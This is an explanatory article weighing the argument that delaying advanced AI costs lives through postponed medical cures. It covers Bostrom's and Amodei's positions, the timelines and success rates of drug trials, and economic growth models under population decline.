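# The cost of delaying AI: expected-value arguments for faster development and the replies to them

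## What is the argument that delaying AI costs lives?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that normally takes human thought. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies are trying to build AI that can do nearly all such work as well as people, and then AI that can do it far better. Many researchers fear that developers could lose control of such systems and that, in the worst case, everyone would die. Some of them want companies or governments to slow or stop development.

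Others answer that slowing down is dangerous too. People die every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure, so delaying AI may delay the cures. Proponents often add that AI could protect humanity against other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics, and that if careful developers hold back, careless ones will build advanced AI first.

### The argument in four premises

The claim about deaths runs as follows:

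1. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths.
3. A delay in AI postpones the cures, so some people die who would have lived on the faster schedule.
4. Anyone who weighs up a delay must count those deaths as a cost, alongside the deaths that the delay might prevent.

If all four hold, delay itself causes deaths, and it is worthwhile only if it does enough good to outweigh them.

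In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses the figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. This includes deaths from every cause, including accidents and violence, so it is the most lives that better medicine could save.

The claim that AI could prevent many of these deaths is a forecast. Bostrom is thinking of cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He works closely with the technology but also has a commercial interest in high expectations for it. Bostrom expects much less from systems just short of human level, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

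A pause in AI development that began today would harm the people who would live long enough to be cured on the faster schedule but not on the slower one. It would not kill the people who die today, because the AI that might have saved them does not exist yet. Amodei's father missed an earlier advance in this way, dying of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If trials and factories hold up a cure for longer than AI research does, a one-year delay in AI would delay the cure by less than a year, and so cause fewer deaths than the cure would prevent in a year.

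The last premise is the moral claim, built into expected-value reasoning, that failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one. Many people think killing is worse. They can accept every factual step of the argument and still deny that a government that pauses AI is to blame for cancer deaths in the way a company would be for deaths its own system caused.

### The same sum as the case for caution

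Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Advocates of caution often reason this way: even a small chance of extinction is a grave matter when eight billion lives are at stake. The argument from delay has the same form with the opposite sign. A simple version needs two lines:

Deaths caused by a delay = deaths per year × years of delay × share of those deaths that AI would have prevented

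Deaths avoided by a delay = world population × reduction in the probability of extinction

A one-year delay leads to at most 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The break-even point for a one-year delay is therefore a reduction of about 0.8 of a percentage point in that probability, or 0.4 if AI would have prevented only half the deaths. For a ten-year delay, it is nearly eight percentage points.

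Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, uses similar reasoning to defend faster development. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points but refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, and both choices are consistent with the calculation above.

The calculation is crude. It counts a child's death the same as a ninety-year-old's, and it leaves out how long and how well the survivors would live, as well as everyone not yet born. But it helps show where the two sides disagree. Because the stakes are enormous on both sides, their size does little to settle the question, and most of the dispute is about how many deaths AI would prevent and how much safer a delay would make AI.

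### A patient deciding on surgery

Roman Yampolskiy and other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misplaced because a person who declines to play is unharmed, whereas humanity without superintelligence keeps losing people to disease and age. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. A bypass operation might kill the patient, but without it the patient runs a small risk every day, and the risk accumulates. The patient can also wait, hoping for a more skilful surgeon.

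Suppose, using invented figures, that without the operation the patient has a 10% chance of dying each year (the *mortality hazard*) and so lives about ten more years on average. The operation has a 20% chance of killing the patient, but if it succeeds, the patient lives thirty more years. Operating now therefore gives an expected 0.8 × 30 = 24 years, which is much better than never operating.

Suppose a better surgeon will be free in a year. A patient who waits has a 90% chance of surviving until the operation and lives, on average, a little under one year in the meantime. For waiting to match the 24 years expected from operating now, the better surgeon must cut the risk of dying in surgery from 20% to just under 15%.

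The healthy time the patient loses by waiting is a *forgone benefit*, or opportunity cost. A patient who values distant years less than near ones applies a *discount rate*. At 3% a year, the thirtieth year of life counts for about two fifths as much as the first.

The operation stands for deploying *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Developers expect to first reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. The *launch risk* is the probability that deploying superintelligence at a given date kills everyone. The surgeon's growing skill stands for progress in *alignment*, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

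*Background risk* is the yearly risk of human extinction from causes other than AI, which exists whether or not anyone develops AI. *Existential risk* is a wider term that covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, even if humanity survives.

The patient may also hope to have children. On a *person-affecting view*, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or will exist whatever the patient decides, so children who may never be born don't count. The lives of possible future people also count on an *impersonal view*. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his paper on timing and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

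Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery has limits. Surgeons know from earlier patients how often a bypass fails, but nobody has such a record for superintelligence. The patient also consents, and others can learn from a failed operation, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would kill people who never agreed to it and leave no one to try again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds for a different reason, which is that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. Bostrom's analogy partly allows for this, since the surgeon may improve, but only as a reason to wait. Amodei thinks the care taken during development matters at least as much as the launch date.

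### From drug approval to superintelligence

The argument that delay has unseen victims is older than the debate over AI. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the US Congress required drug makers to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe. During the 1970s the economists Sam Peltzman and Milton Friedman argued that the stricter rules did patients more harm than good, because they kept useful medicines off the market. Hardly anyone complains when officials delay a good drug, since the patients who die waiting for it do not know that it would have saved them. Officials who approve a harmful drug, however, will see its victims in the newspapers, so they have a reason to be too cautious.

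The same could be true of officials who regulate AI. The parallel is weaker for the danger of approving something too early, because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug, and most of the harm is limited to the people who took it.

Bostrom introduced the cost of delay to the study of humanity's long-term future in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), though he concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed once future generations count. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he observed that the interests of existing people favour speed, because they are likely to die within a century and advanced technology might save them. An early reply, in the notes to an online reading group's discussion, *Superintelligence 27*, was that once people have a reasonable chance of living much longer by some other route, they have more to lose and should again be wary of trading safety for speed.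 Bostrom now similarly says that if an effective treatment for ageing arrived without AGI, it could make sense to wait considerably longer before launching AGI.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the argument most bluntly in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which says that any slowing of AI will cost lives and calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. Bostrom's 2026 paper is far more careful. In its explicit models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. Bostrom also reverses the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". By the end of November 2026 the line had become a slogan. The forum user wolajacy repeated it in *Despite the risks, this is the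 best chance to jump* (2026) and argued that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

### Accelerating, pacing and pausing

How many people might die because of a delay depends on the kind of delay. *Accelerating* AI means making it arrive sooner than it otherwise would, for instance by spending more on research or removing legal obstacles. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A *pause* stops the development of more capable AI for a set time or until a condition is met.

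To pace AI development, Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days after developing a markedly stronger model before using it to improve later ones. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and plans for advanced AI. *AI 2040*, by his colleagues Kokotajlo, Larsen and others (2026), recommends a much longer delay, in which the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

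At today's death rate, about 10 million people die in two months and about 620 million in ten years. Under the argument from delay, these are the most deaths that the two proposals could cause. The figures would be correct only if superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived and medicine made no progress without it.

Pauses differ among themselves as well. Bostrom describes three:

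- The leading developer stops for a while and uses up some of its lead over competitors. The pause ends by itself when they catch up.
- A government imposes a moratorium, which can last longer and might stay in place longer than it should.
- Countries agree on a prohibition. If they enforce it tightly, AI development has nowhere left to go, and the ban could become permanent.

A single company can also make its pause conditional. Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends this kind of pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. The company moves its researchers to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its example does not lead others to stop. Such a pause would cause little delay if it failed, so the argument from delay is much weaker against it than against a lasting global ban.

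### Who holds which view in late 2026

Barnett favours acceleration because he expects very large benefits for people alive today, thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and doubts that delay would make extinction much less likely.

Bostrom favors moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

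In September Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of capabilities, and in November he repeated the call but rejected a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He saw little use in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Dave Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September proposal. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

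The AI Futures Project wants to go further. Lifland writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, seek an international agreement to slow down, and resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

Katja Grace argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. She sees little risk of an extremely long halt.

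According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date under which nations would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. He adds that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

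## How much could AI speed up medical progress?

The number of deaths a delay could cause depends on how quickly advanced AI would lead to treatments. In the best-known optimistic forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that AI could fit the biomedical progress of the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10, a period he calls the "compressed 21st century". Those 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer.

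### Why tenfold?

Amodei argues that more intelligence helps research little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force short of planes gains little from training more pilots. Experiments can take days or weeks on cells, months on animals and years on people. Good data about living tissue are scarce, and clever analysis cannot replace missing data. The body is so complex that it is hard to predict the effects of changing one part. Law, ethics and habit also limit what researchers may do to people and how fast. Amodei expects AI to loosen many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

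He still thinks that greater intelligence would speed up biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He argues that a shortage of ingenuity holds these discoveries back, for several reasons. The same few scientists often make them, and many could have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Successful projects also often started small, with little funding. And because many discoveries do not depend on one another, a large workforce of AI scientists could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

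He doubts that AI could speed up medical progress a hundredfold, because experiments take a minimum amount of time and some can't start until others finish. Too many things would have to work the first time to get a century of progress in one year.

Amodei presents the tenfold figure as a guess, and his evidence for it can be interpreted in other ways. Scientists who succeed once attract money and talented students, which would also make the same names recur. Amodei chose the CRISPR example with hindsight, and it does not show how many other neglected ideas were worth pursuing.

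Amodei's forecast for the end of the period includes preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He expected all this 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036, if powerful AI came early. In September 2026 he gave a range of five to ten years, which leads to the same dates.

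In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, and warns that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it. At that speed, a drug that AI designed on its first day would reach patients in about year eight, and one designed in year five would arrive in about year thirteen. The compressed century therefore requires much faster trials as well as faster discovery.

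### One drug, from target to patient

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and often kills within five years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, began looking for a treatment around 2019.

Drug developers usually start with a *target*, a molecule in the body that contributes to the disease. Insilico's software picked out an enzyme called TNIK. The company then used generative AI to design molecules that block TNIK, tested them and chose one, now called rentosertib, as its drug candidate. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) reports that getting from target to candidate took about 18 months. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI in drug development.

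In the phase 1 trial that followed, researchers gave the drug to 78 healthy volunteers to check its safety and see how the body processes it. In phase 2, they tried it on 71 patients. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in phase 3, which it describes as the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. About seven years have passed since the search began, and the stage that AI shortened took only a year and a half of that time.

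The table shows how long each stage usually takes and how many drugs get through it. The figures for human trials and regulatory review come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group that followed drugs in development from 2011 to 2020. The success rates in the first two rows are estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010.

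| Stage | Usual length | Share that pass | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, from target to candidate | 3–5 years | about 50% | Finds targets and designs molecules, with the clearest time savings so far |
| Safety tests on cells and animals | about 1 year | about 70% | Could predict some toxic effects without an experiment |
| Phase 1, safety in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% | Better-designed molecules could fail less often |
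| Phase 2, first test of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% | Better targets could raise the pass rate |
| Phase 3, large comparison | 3.3 years | 58% | Could speed up recruitment, but doctors must still follow the patients |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | Could speed up the preparation and checking of documents |

The whole process takes about 15 years. Multiplying the last four success rates gives the share of drugs entering human trials that reach the market, about 8%. By the trade group's figures, trials and review take 10.5 years, longer than Amodei's seven to eight. Estimates vary depending on which drugs they cover and whether they include the gaps between phases.

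### If discovery took no time at all

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four of them for discovery. If AI made discovery instant, eight years would remain, and the drug would arrive only 1.5 times as fast. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why speeding up one part of a computation has a limited effect on the whole:

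Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original total time taken by the stage that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that stage becomes. If discovery takes a third of the time (p = 1/3), making it ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.43, and even making it instantaneous gives only 1.5. For the drug to arrive ten times as fast, all the stages together would have to take about 14 months.

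This does not refute Amodei, because his tenfold figure is for the number of discoveries per year, whereas Amdahl's law here describes the wait for a single drug. A car maker that expands from one factory to ten identical ones produces ten times as many cars, though each car still takes as long to build. Similarly, AI could put ten times as many candidates into trials, and after the first eight years ten times as many new drugs could arrive each year.

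For that to happen, though, hospitals would need to run about ten times as many trials, with enough patients and money for all of them, or more of the drug candidates would have to work. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate from 29% to 58% and the other rates stayed the same, twice as many drugs would reach the market from the same number entering trials.

Parallel work also helps less when each attempt depends on the results of the last. If a treatment for ageing needs five versions, each based on what doctors learned from patients who took the previous one, testing a thousand molecules at once does little to shorten the wait.

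### Results from AI-designed drugs

Rentosertib provides some of the best evidence so far. In the phase 2 trial, researchers randomly assigned the 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath.

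AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained 98 millilitres on average (95% confidence interval 11 to 186), while the 17 on placebo lost 20 (−116 to 76). The difference was about 119 millilitres in the drug's favour. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts it between about −10 and 250, so chance could still explain it. Seven of the patients on this schedule had serious adverse events, against three on placebo, though these counts can include events that the drug did not cause. Insilico's chief executive was the study's corresponding author. The study called for larger and longer trials. The results justify one, but they do not show that the drug keeps patients alive.

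In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted trials of AI-discovered drugs completed by the end of 2023. The drugs succeeded in 21 of 24 phase 1 trials, much better than the usual half, but in only 4 of 10 phase 2 trials. With so few trials, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 74%. This suggests that AI is good at designing molecules people can tolerate, but its ability to choose the right target remains unproven. If phase 1 success rose to 85% and nothing else changed, the share of drugs entering human trials that reach the market would rise from about 8% to 13%.

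Some prominent drug candidates have failed. BenevolentAI's eczema drug missed its efficacy goals in a phase 2 trial in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for a blood-vessel disorder of the brain after early signs of benefit faded.

The candidate closest to approval is arguably zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. Two American companies, Nimbus and Schrödinger, designed it with software that combines physical simulation and machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. In a phase 3 trial, 35% of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% of those taking Sotyktu, an existing drug that acts on the same target. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects to decide on the drug in mid-March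 2027. Zasocitinib shows that computation can help produce a better molecule for a target that biologists already understand, but this is less helpful for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the right target is still in doubt.

### More hypotheses than tests

If AI speeds up thinking more than it speeds up experiments, untested ideas should pile up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found signs of this when they surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Respondents said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which went into more research. More said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk.

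The survey covered scientists in general, not only medical researchers, and relied on their own estimates. Google, which sells AI to scientists, ran it with its subsidiary Google DeepMind and a group at MIT. If anything, Google's commercial interest makes the survey's less flattering result more credible. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. Hall (2026) likewise reports, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that AI is less help in the laboratory.

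OpenAI's records of how scientists use ChatGPT are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most scientists.

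Extra hypotheses can still be useful when they add to a backlog. A laboratory with a hundred ideas and time to test five will learn more if AI can pick the best five. How much AI helps then depends on how good its predictions are, and so far few AI-selected drugs have completed the trials that could measure this.

### The sceptics' case

Drug developers have heard similar promises before. In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. This happened even as chemists learned to make and test vastly more molecules and reading DNA became far faster and cheaper. Scannell's team blamed several things, including stricter regulators and the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs.

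Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist and longtime columnist on the drug industry, has made a related criticism of AI. He argues that most of the money and time goes to drugs that fail in people, because the target was wrong or the drug was unexpectedly toxic. Designing molecules faster does not fix this, and it could fill trials with more drugs that fail for the same reasons.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu left AI-driven scientific breakthroughs out of his 2024 estimate of AI's effect on growth because he thought large ones were unlikely within ten years. AI has improved very quickly since then, which weakens his forecast about discovery but has much less bearing on how long a trial must follow its patients.

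### Could better prediction or reform speed up trials?

Scannell's later work supports a more hopeful view. In 2016 he and Jim Bosley modelled the search for drugs and found that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients can help more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. AI that modelled disease well enough to predict those results would reduce failures in phase 2, which has the lowest pass rate of any stage. Amodei imagines this kind of AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments and invents new methods, and he thinks sceptics go wrong by picturing a tool that only analyses existing data.

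He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the arithmetic is on his side. For a standard trial, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

Patients per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the size of the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. A trial of a weak drug (d = 0.2) needs about 400 patients per group, but a trial of a strong one (d = 0.8) needs only 25. However well the drug works, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand.

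Covid-19 vaccines show how fast trials can go. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines after about nine months of development, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. But the virus was spreading so fast that researchers needed only a few months to see whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. A trial of an anti-ageing drug could take decades to show whether it extends people's lives.

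Researchers could avoid that wait by using a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as a blood marker that changes early and predicts the later outcome. Amodei wants regulators to set standards now for accepting surrogates, computer predictions of toxicity and simulated control groups, so that companies can use these methods as soon as they work. But a treatment can improve a surrogate without improving the outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. In a large trial that reported its first results in 1989, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

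AI might find better surrogate endpoints, but regulators can't trust them until researchers have compared them with what eventually happens to patients. For diseases that progress slowly, the first treatments may therefore need long trials even if later ones do not. Better prediction could speed up drugs for infections or fast-growing cancers considerably sooner than drugs for ageing, but the largest estimates of lives lost to delay depend on treating ageing.

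### From a cure to fewer deaths

A cure saves lives only when it reaches people. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the mid-twentieth century, but it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He points to the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and he hopes for treatments that are easier to deliver, such as a malaria vaccine that works after a single dose. He is less confident about distribution than about the inventions themselves, since it depends on governments, money and people's willingness to accept treatment.

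Eliminating cancer in a rich country would raise life expectancy by only about three years, because most people who get cancer are old and many would soon die of something else. Large gains in lifespan therefore require progress against many diseases at once or against ageing itself.

### What a year's delay would cost

Delaying AI by a year can delay a new drug by a full year, even if trials take eight years. Suppose AI arrives in 2030 and immediately designs a drug that nobody would otherwise find for decades. After eight years of trials, patients get it in 2038. If AI arrives in 2031, the trials still take eight years, so patients get the drug in 2039.

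A one-year delay in AI delays a cure by less than a year if something else is also holding the cure up. For example, testing a drug against ageing might require a reliable blood marker, and the long study needed to establish one might finish in 2035 whatever happens to AI. Designing the drug in 2030 rather than 2034 would then not get it tested any sooner. A shortage of trial places has a similar effect. If hospitals already have more good candidate drugs than they can test, another year's supply changes little unless the new candidates are better.

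Ordinary research also continues in the meantime. Suppose AI would make medical progress k times as fast. During a one-year delay, scientists still make a year's worth of ordinary progress, which AI would have made in 1/k of a year. The delay therefore postpones later cures by:

1 − 1/k years

With Amodei's tenfold acceleration, a one-year delay postpones cures by about 11 months. If AI made medical progress only 1.5 times as fast, because trials remained slow and each round of treatments depended on the last, the same delay would postpone them by four months. The loss would be smaller still if the delay applied only to the most capable general systems and researchers could keep using existing models and specialised medical AI.

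The previous section calculated that a one-year delay breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, assuming that every cure comes a full year late. If AI makes medical progress ten times faster and the other assumptions stay the same, the break-even reduction falls to about 0.7 percentage points. If AI makes progress only 1.5 times faster, it falls to about 0.26 percentage points.

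## Does long-run progress depend on AI?

A delay in AI does less harm if ordinary research keeps producing cures in the meantime, but some economists doubt that research can keep up its present pace. Living standards rise because people have new ideas, and each improvement takes more researchers than the last. Birth rates have fallen so far that the world's population will probably start to shrink this century. If nothing makes up for the resulting shortage of researchers, progress will slow and could almost stop. On this argument, humanity needs AI just to keep advancing as fast as it does now.

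### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split economic growth into two parts:

Economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

The four economists measured growth by the rise in *total factor productivity*, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated the number of researchers by calculating how many highly educated workers American spending on research, software and other intellectual property could have hired. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, this research effort rose 23-fold, while productivity growth fell by a little under half. A given amount of research therefore added about one forty-first as much to growth in the 2000s as in the 1930s.

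Individual fields show the same pattern. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but each doubling eventually took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year in crop breeding and in work to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. At that rate, research effort has to double every 14 years to keep progress steady.

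These figures depend on what counts as an idea. The economists count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and a 1% increase in wheat yield means more grain today than it did in 1930, so researchers who added the same number of tonnes every year would appear to be getting less productive. Bloom and colleagues concede that their real finding is that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out that this does not by itself end growth. The American economy kept growing throughout the period because research effort rose fast enough to compensate.

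### Why growth follows the number of researchers

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out what happens when research effort can't keep rising so fast. He starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use one spreadsheet program. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it.

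Call the stock of ideas A and the number of researchers R. Leaving out constants, a simple version of the model is:

Growth rate of A = R / A^β

The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones puts it at about 3 for the US economy. At that value, each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping growth at the same rate takes 2³ = 8 times as many researchers.

For A to grow at a constant rate, R must grow as fast as A^β, which grows β times as fast as A. So in the long run:

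Growth rate of A = growth rate of R / β

If income per person rises in proportion to A, it grows a third as fast as the number of researchers. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as a larger share of people go into research, but not forever. If the population grows by 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 0.33% a year and take about 210 years to double. Economists call this a *semi-endogenous* growth model, because research drives growth but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

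American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, doubling every 35 years. But Jones attributes most of the growth since the 1950s to changes that can't continue indefinitely.

| Source of US growth since the 1950s | Percentage points a year | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| More people doing research, as a share of the population | 0.7 | Only until the share stops rising |
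| More education | 0.5 | Years of schooling have levelled off |
| Better use of people and capital, including less discrimination | 0.3 | Only while there is waste left to remove |
| More people in work, as a share of the population | 0.2 | Only until the share stops rising |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Only while the population grows |

Jones describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes that incomes grow a third as fast as the number of researchers, but studies of migration have found effects two to four times as large. Those studies may partly measure business moving from one region to another. If they are right, though, population growth of 1% a year would produce long-run income growth of around 1% a year, rather than the 0.33% that Jones's assumption implies. In both cases, incomes rise ever more slowly once the number of researchers stops growing.

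### The empty planet

A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay the same size. The world average is 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. The UN (2024) projects that the world population will grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly by 2100.

The decline could come sooner. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that global fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Past experience suggests that fertility is unlikely to recover. Geruso and Spears (2026) found in *The Likelihood of Persistently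 Low Global Fertility* that the number of children women have over their lifetimes has not rebounded after falling to a low level.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, put a shrinking population into his model. Suppose the number of researchers falls by 1% a year. All the research that anyone will ever do then adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's level, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A finite amount of research produces a finite stock of ideas, so income per person levels off:

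Final income / present income = (1 + βg / η)^(1/β)

Here g is the present growth rate of ideas and η is the yearly decline in population. With β = 3 and both rates at 1%, the ratio of final to present living standards is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Another plausible set of values gives 1.9. Living standards would stop rising at 60 to 90% above today's, a gain that takes only 24 to 32 years at 2% growth a year. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", after a book on population decline by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

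By Jones's formula, half of the remaining gain would take about 50 to 75 years to arrive if the population shrank by 1% a year, and about 85 to 133 years if it shrank by 0.5% a year.

Jones stresses that this is not a forecast. Groups with large families could become a larger share of the population, or medicine could reduce deaths enough for the population to grow despite low fertility. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) notes that societies with fewer children also spend less on housing and childcare, which frees money for research. This could postpone the slowdown, but the share of income that a society can spend on research is also limited.

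### A long pause or a dangerous plateau

In Jones's model nobody gets poorer. Two other writers explain why stagnation could still be a disaster.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects falling fertility to shrink the world economy and nearly stop innovation, perhaps for centuries, unless human-level AI comes first. He thinks growth would resume once high-fertility groups such as the Amish had replaced most of today's population. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate, they would take nearly 300 years to reach 8 billion. No one knows whether such groups would keep having large families or care much about innovation.

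The philosopher William MacAskill worries more about where progress stops. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that humanity could get stuck at a level of technology where people can make terrible weapons but cannot yet defend themselves. Even a small yearly risk of extinction would then accumulate. A hypothetical risk of 0.1% a year would add up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. This is a reason to move beyond the present level only if later technology is safer, and some of it could be more dangerous.

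### Researchers without births

If AI could produce ideas, progress would no longer depend on population. Jones explains in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that developers could run a million copies of a capable AI researcher, none of which would need years of schooling. The OECD counts fewer than 10 million full-time human researchers worldwide. The supply of AI researchers would depend on chips, electricity and money, all of which companies can increase far faster than parents can raise children.

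In his 2021 paper, Jones models machines that take over a share α of research tasks while the population grows at rate n:

Growth rate of ideas = n / (β − α)

If β were 2/3, growth would explode once machines did two thirds of the research. But with β = 3, automating all of it (α = 1) would raise long-run growth only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, and with a shrinking population, incomes would still level off. This is because people in this version of the model still make all the goods, including the machines that do the research. Once machines can make goods too, they can build more machines, which do more research, and growth in the model no longer depends on a growing population.

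The formula may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out how much faster machines improve than people do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'.

### Can AI do research yet?

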